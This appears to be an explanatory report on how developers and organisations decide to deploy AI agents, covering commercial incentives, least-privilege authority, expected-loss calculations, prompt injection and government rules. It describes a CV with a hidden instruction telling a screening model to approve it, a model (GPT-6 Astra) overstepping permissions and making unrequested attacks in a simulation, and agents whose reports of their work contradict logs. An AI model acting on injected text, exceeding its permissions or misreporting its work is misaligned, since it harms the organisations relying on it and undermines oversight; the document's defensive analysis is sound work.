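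### How commercial interest affects the weighing

When a developer weighs the benefits of deploying AI against the risks, its own income depends on the decision. Amodei warned in September that commercial incentives could start a race to the bottom. Two months later, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, so it now answers to shareholders who may expect fast growth.

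Calvin argued that Anthropic's conduct contradicts its caution, citing, among other things, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the company's retreat from its earlier promises to slow down or stop. In reply, Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as declining to sell to companies based in China and filtering biology requests very strictly. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also cited the four months for which Anthropic held back Mythos, which he said probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months.

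These sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic does not simply maximise its short-term revenue. They do not show that it gives the public's interests full weight, since a company can give up some income and still accept more risk than the people exposed to it would. thezvi agrees that several of the decisions were costly, but thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to make some of them. Amodei also chose what to include in his list, as Calvin did in his.

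Caution can also be profitable, because restricting a model can make it look more powerful and rules that a company already meets can burden its rivals. Tech Trenches suggests that Anthropic presented a risk it had disclosed to investors as a sign of leadership once its shares were trading. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the November essay, but this is weak evidence about how investors saw the delay, because the company joined a major index that day and funds that track the index had to buy the shares.

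Amodei defends Anthropic's commercial success as a means to safety. He argues that a leading company shows that a business can act responsibly and still succeed, and that rivals copy its practices to attract staff and customers. He calls this a race to the top. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says the companies then take more interest in those practices. He says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, and admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi responds to that admission by arguing that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

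The strategy therefore works only if rivals copy the precautions more than the speed. Recruitment stories are not enough to show whether they do. That would require a record of which safeguards other companies adopted after Anthropic did, and whether they also brought their releases forward. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing its delay, so a leading rival was not slowing down at that point.

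Commercial interest is hardest to detect when a company both sets the condition for ending a delay and judges whether it has met that condition. Anthropic could make its January decision easier to trust by first publishing the security and alignment results it requires. The outside evaluators who already have employee-like access could confirm when pretraining starts and report whether the results met the standard.

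## How an organisation decides whether to deploy an AI agent

A bank, hospital or ministry that adopts an AI agent has no say in how the developer trained the model, but it does decide what the agent can read, which tools it can use, and which actions it can take without a person's approval. Together these make up the agent's authority. The same model can do much more harm if it can pay invoices than if it can only draft letters. An organisation therefore has to decide how much authority to grant, as well as whether to adopt an agent at all.

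### How authority creates risk

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries warn that an agent's privileges determine how much risk it can introduce. They describe an imaginary company that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save trouble, the company gives the agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all of the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments. This sets off no alarm because the logs show a trusted agent at work.

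The company could have prevented much of this damage without a better model. If the agent had been able to propose payments but not approve them, the attacker would also have had to fool a member of staff. If the company had checked permissions at every payment, it would have had more chances to notice the intrusion. The general rule, which security specialists call least privilege, is to give each person or program only the access its task requires.

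Many organisations do not follow this rule. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access controls consistently. It also cites an IBM finding that 97% of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. The IBM finding does not establish that missing controls cause incidents, because it has no comparison group. Organisations without an incident may lack them just as often.

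### Comparing levels of authority

Suppose a company is considering an agent to deal with its suppliers. With full authority to send messages and pay invoices, the agent would be worth $400,000 a year, but there would be an 8% chance each year of an incident that costs $6 million. If the agent could only write drafts for staff to check and send, it would be worth $250,000 a year, with a 1% chance of the same incident. The company could also grant full authority and spend $70,000 a year on controls that reduce the chance of an incident from 8% to 3%.

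| Option | Benefit per year | Cost of controls | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full authority | $400,000 | None | $480,000 | −$80,000 |
| Drafts only | $250,000 | None | $60,000 | $190,000 |
| Full authority with controls | $400,000 | $70,000 | $180,000 | $150,000 |

A company that considered only full authority without controls would reject the agent and miss the $190,000 a year it could gain by using the agent for drafts. The controls add $230,000 to the value of full authority, but drafts are still the better choice unless the controls bring the yearly chance of an incident below about 2.3%.

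The best choice also depends on how much an incident would cost:

- Below $1.4 million, the company should grant full authority and skip the controls.
- Between $1.4 million and $4 million, it should grant full authority and pay for them.
- Between $4 million and $25 million, it should allow drafts only.
- Above $25 million, it should not use the agent.

Two companies could therefore buy the same agent, face the same chances of an incident and rightly give it different authority.

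Limiting the damage from each incident can be worth more than making incidents less likely. Suppose the organisation spent the $70,000 on a daily payment limit and a separate store for confidential contracts. The chance of an incident would still be 8% a year, but an incident would cost only $1 million. Full authority would then be worth $250,000 a year, more than any option in the table.

The value of the drafts-only option depends on staff reading the drafts. If they approve everything without looking, the company faces the same 8% risk as if the agent had full authority, but gets only the smaller benefit of drafts, and loses $230,000 a year. This could happen gradually as the number of drafts grows. At the software company He and colleagues studied, for example, people reviewed a smaller share of the code as AI helped staff produce more of it.

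A company can't estimate these chances from its own history alone. Ten years without an incident would be normal if the yearly chance were 1%, but would still happen about three times in four if it were 3%. The company also needs evidence from staged attacks and from incidents at similar organisations.

### When a more capable model justifies less use

An organisation might expect to use an agent more widely whenever the developer improves the model. Choi's model of a single firm shows how the opposite could be true. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d, to maximise

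profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is the AI's capability and μ measures how well the firm has organised its work to benefit from the AI. The term α²/2 is the cost of reorganising, which grows faster as use spreads. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance that an attack succeeds, and λαθ is the damage if it does. The factor λ is larger when a break-in would do more damage, for example because the firm has not divided its network or restricted access to its data.

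Capability appears in the damage term because Choi assumes that firms with weak controls give more capable models more authority, not that capability does damage by itself. For example, a firm might let a basic model summarise patients' letters and let a better one update their records.

Wider deployment gives attackers more ways in, so the firm has to spend more on defence. When λθ is greater than 1, the best security spending is α(√(λθ) − 1). Substituting this into the profit formula gives the best level of deployment:

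α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

With no security risk, it would be θ + μ. Each small increase in θ adds the same amount to the AI's productive value, but it also raises the cost of defence and the remaining damage. When λ is above 1 and θ is below λ, the increase in defence costs and damage outweighs the added value, so improving the model leads the firm to deploy less.

The table shows the best level of deployment when μ is 2. Choi based the two values of λ on IBM's average costs for a data breach, which were $3.48 million in retail and $9.77 million in healthcare.

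| Capability θ | Retail, λ = 0.71 | Healthcare, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.23 | 1.68 |

In retail, deployment keeps rising as the AI's capability rises. In healthcare, deployment falls by a third as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, and the firm's profit falls from 1.13 to 0.50. A healthcare firm choosing between those two models should keep the older one. Switching would become profitable only when a new model reached a capability of 4.5, nine times the old model's.

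These figures do not predict outcomes for real hospitals. Choi uses the breach costs only to rank industries, and notes that no dataset records how much authority organisations give to AI systems of different capability. The result also depends on the link between capability and authority. If a firm keeps an agent's authority fixed when it upgrades the model, θ drops out of the damage term and better models always justify wider deployment.

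Choi's model also leaves out ways that capability could affect risk directly. Choi acknowledges that better AI might help a firm detect attacks and enforce its access rules. But a more capable AI model may also overstep more often with the same permissions, as GPT-6 Astra did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. An organisation should therefore test an upgraded model with the old permissions before it considers granting more.

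Choi distinguishes between two kinds of protection, which is useful even without the exact numbers. Monitoring and incident response make a successful attack less likely, while restricting access and separating data reduce the damage. Organisations can increase the first kind fairly quickly, but the second often requires rebuilding systems over several years. In Choi's model, lowering λ to 1 or less removes the range in which better AI leads organisations to use it less.

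When an attack also harms customers or other companies, the firm deploys more AI than is best for society. Choi prefers rules that require firms to limit the damage over rules that cap their use of AI. A cap reduces the number of places where an attack could start but does not make the remaining systems easier to contain.

### Prompt injection as a permanent risk

Any agent that reads material from strangers is exposed to prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that organisations should plan for it as a permanent risk and compares it with SQL injection. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by making databases treat a visitor's input only as data, but today's language models cannot enforce that separation.

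David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate can hide a line in a CV telling the system to approve the application, and the model may follow that instruction. Developers can make this less likely by marking outside text as data or training the model to give it less weight. He warns against relying on filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and against products whose sellers claim they stop prompt injection altogether.

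He advises organisations to assume that an attacker could use any tool the agent can use, and to ask what the worst result would be. If the risk that remains after precautions is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model. The risk is probably acceptable for an agent that answers questions from published leaflets, since an attacker would gain little beyond a wrong answer. An agent that reads public email and can change suppliers' bank details would probably be too risky unless something outside the model checked each change.

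David C also recommends a simple rule for setting permissions, which comes from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a customer's email could then look up that customer's order, but not another customer's. It also could not issue a refund, because the customer has no right to issue one, so a member of staff or a conventional program with fixed rules would have to approve it. The company would lose some of the benefit of automation, but an instruction hidden in the email could do much less damage.

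David C gives no success rates for prompt injection, and his advice does not depend on them. Published rates are a poor guide to how often attacks on a particular agent will succeed. The six cyber agencies caution that current test results can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions.

An organisation that wants a useful estimate of how often attacks would succeed should test its agent on a copy of its own systems, with the permissions the agent will have once deployed. Testers should change their attacks after each failed attempt and count harmful actions separately from strange replies. They should also record how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, because an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect security score.

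Even a good result may not justify full authority. Suppose the agent in the earlier example receives 50 hostile messages a year, and any successful one causes the $6 million incident. If its defences stop 99% of them, the chance of at least one success is still about 40%. To bring that chance below 2.3%, the defences would have to let through fewer than about one message in 2,100. Testers would need more than 6,000 attempts with no successes to show this with 95% confidence, and real attackers would keep changing their methods afterwards. It is far easier to verify that the agent's power to make large payments has been removed.

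Some tasks do not need an agent. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) warned that engineers would be tempted to use language models for everything because they are versatile and easy to set up, even when a specialised system might be safer. The six agencies suggest that organisations consider simplifying or abolishing a repetitive process before automating it.

### Official advice and rules

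The six agencies take the most cautious position. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Until security practices and tests mature, they say, organisations should prioritise reversibility and containing damage over efficiency. CISA (2026), one of the six, announced the guidance on 1 May.

Taken literally, this advice would rule out even the drafts-only agent in the example if it read confidential contracts. But the same guidance recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if organisations used agents only for low-risk tasks, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go further than they advise. Because the guidance is also not binding, it works best as a default that an organisation departs from only with good reason.

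US civilian agencies have binding rules, but these depend more on the decision an AI system affects than on what the system can access. The main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output materially affects people's rights, services or safety, or sensitive federal resources. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them and keep them under human oversight. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, agencies must safely stop using AI that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of the requirements.

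An assistant that arranges meetings might fall outside the rules for high-impact AI because nobody uses its output to decide anyone's rights. But if it can read every employee's mail, a prompt injection could still cause a serious leak. A federal agency therefore needs a separate security assessment for systems that are not high-impact.

In US federal hiring, the level of scrutiny an AI tool receives can depend on how officials use it. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, urged agencies to use more AI in recruitment. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that a tool that summarises applications is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the applicant's record and decides on that basis, but is high-impact if the official merely approves the tool's output. FedScoop's *OPM memo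 attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) presents the change as a way to exempt many such uses from closer scrutiny.

The distinction is sensible, because a signature adds no protection if the person signing has not checked anything. It is also a partial defence against a hidden instruction in a CV, since an official who reads the record could see that the candidate lacks the qualifications. But it is hard to enforce. An official screening 200 applicants in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and may gradually stop reading the records and rely on the summaries. Even officials who read the record may look less carefully at someone the tool has described as weak. An agency could monitor the quality of review by recording how often officials open the original application and how often they disagree with the tool.

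By contrast, the US Department of War (2026) told commanders in its January AI strategy to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy does not define alignment, which could mean that AI systems do what their users intend or that parts of the department agree with one another. Under either reading, it treats delay as the greater danger, but it does not estimate either risk.

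The strategy's practical instructions also favour speed. The department wants to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and it has set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Its projects include agents for office work and agents that support battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. Managers must report how quickly they deploy AI. The department also wants to measure how much people use it and how it affects missions, but the strategy does not require a count of failures.

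Speed can matter more in war than in business, because an enemy may exploit a delay that a customer would tolerate. This is a good reason to adopt some systems quickly, but it is weaker for systems that could kill people in a mistaken attack than for those that draft personnel reports, where mistakes are easy to correct. A 30-day target also leaves little time to learn from others. The UK results on GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks became public 25 days after its rollout began, so a department that deployed it on day 30 would have had five days to respond.

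Later policy put more weight on control. A presidential memorandum in June urged national security agencies to adopt AI faster and told them to guard the most advanced models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires suppliers' contracts to include assurance of this. Such contracts can require a supplier to prove how its model performs in tests, but the armed forces decide what an agent can access and do, so they remain responsible for much of the risk.

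At the invented company, giving the agent full authority without controls was worth $270,000 a year less than limiting it to drafts. An executive who chose full authority because the company needed to move quickly would have to show that acting faster brought in at least that much more each year.

### When to cut back an agent's authority

The six agencies recommend granting authority in stages and using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend it and when to withdraw it. Several signs justify cutting it back, at least until someone has investigated:

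| Sign | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts to use tools become more common | An attacker is refining an attack, or the agent is trying to exceed its permissions | Suspend the tools involved and examine what the agent had been reading |
| The agent's account of its work does not match the logs | Error, deception or a compromised component | Allow drafts only |
| The agent has permissions that nobody approved | Careless configuration, or an intruder | Revoke them and check connected agents |
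| Staff approve almost everything within seconds | Human review has stopped working | Remove the riskiest actions and reduce the number of approvals |
| Nobody can trace the cause of a mistake | Poor records, or too many agents passing work to one another | Stop agents from delegating tasks |
| The supplier has changed the model | Earlier tests may no longer apply | Restore the old version or limit authority until new tests are complete |

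None of these signs proves an attack is under way. Failed tool calls, for example, often come from ordinary software faults. But David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so investigating the failures may reveal the attack early.

The logs are useful only if the agent cannot alter them. The agencies describe an agent with permission to install updates across a company's computers. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. Its permissions allow both, so it does both, and the company loses the evidence of what happened. The agencies therefore advise keeping logs where agents cannot write to them and requiring a person to approve any deletion.

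Waiting for proof is usually a mistake when a temporary cutback in the agent's authority is cheap. In the example, reducing the agent from full authority to writing drafts for a month would cost the company $12,500 in lost benefit. If that would prevent a $6 million incident, it is worthwhile whenever the warning sign raises the chance of one that month by more than about 0.2 percentage points. The company should set the thresholds in advance and name someone who can act on them without calling a meeting.

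The cutback also has to be possible in practice. If the company has moved the staff who used to check invoices to other jobs, it may be unable to go back to having the agent only write drafts without paying suppliers late. It can test this by switching the agent to drafts for a few days while nothing is wrong.
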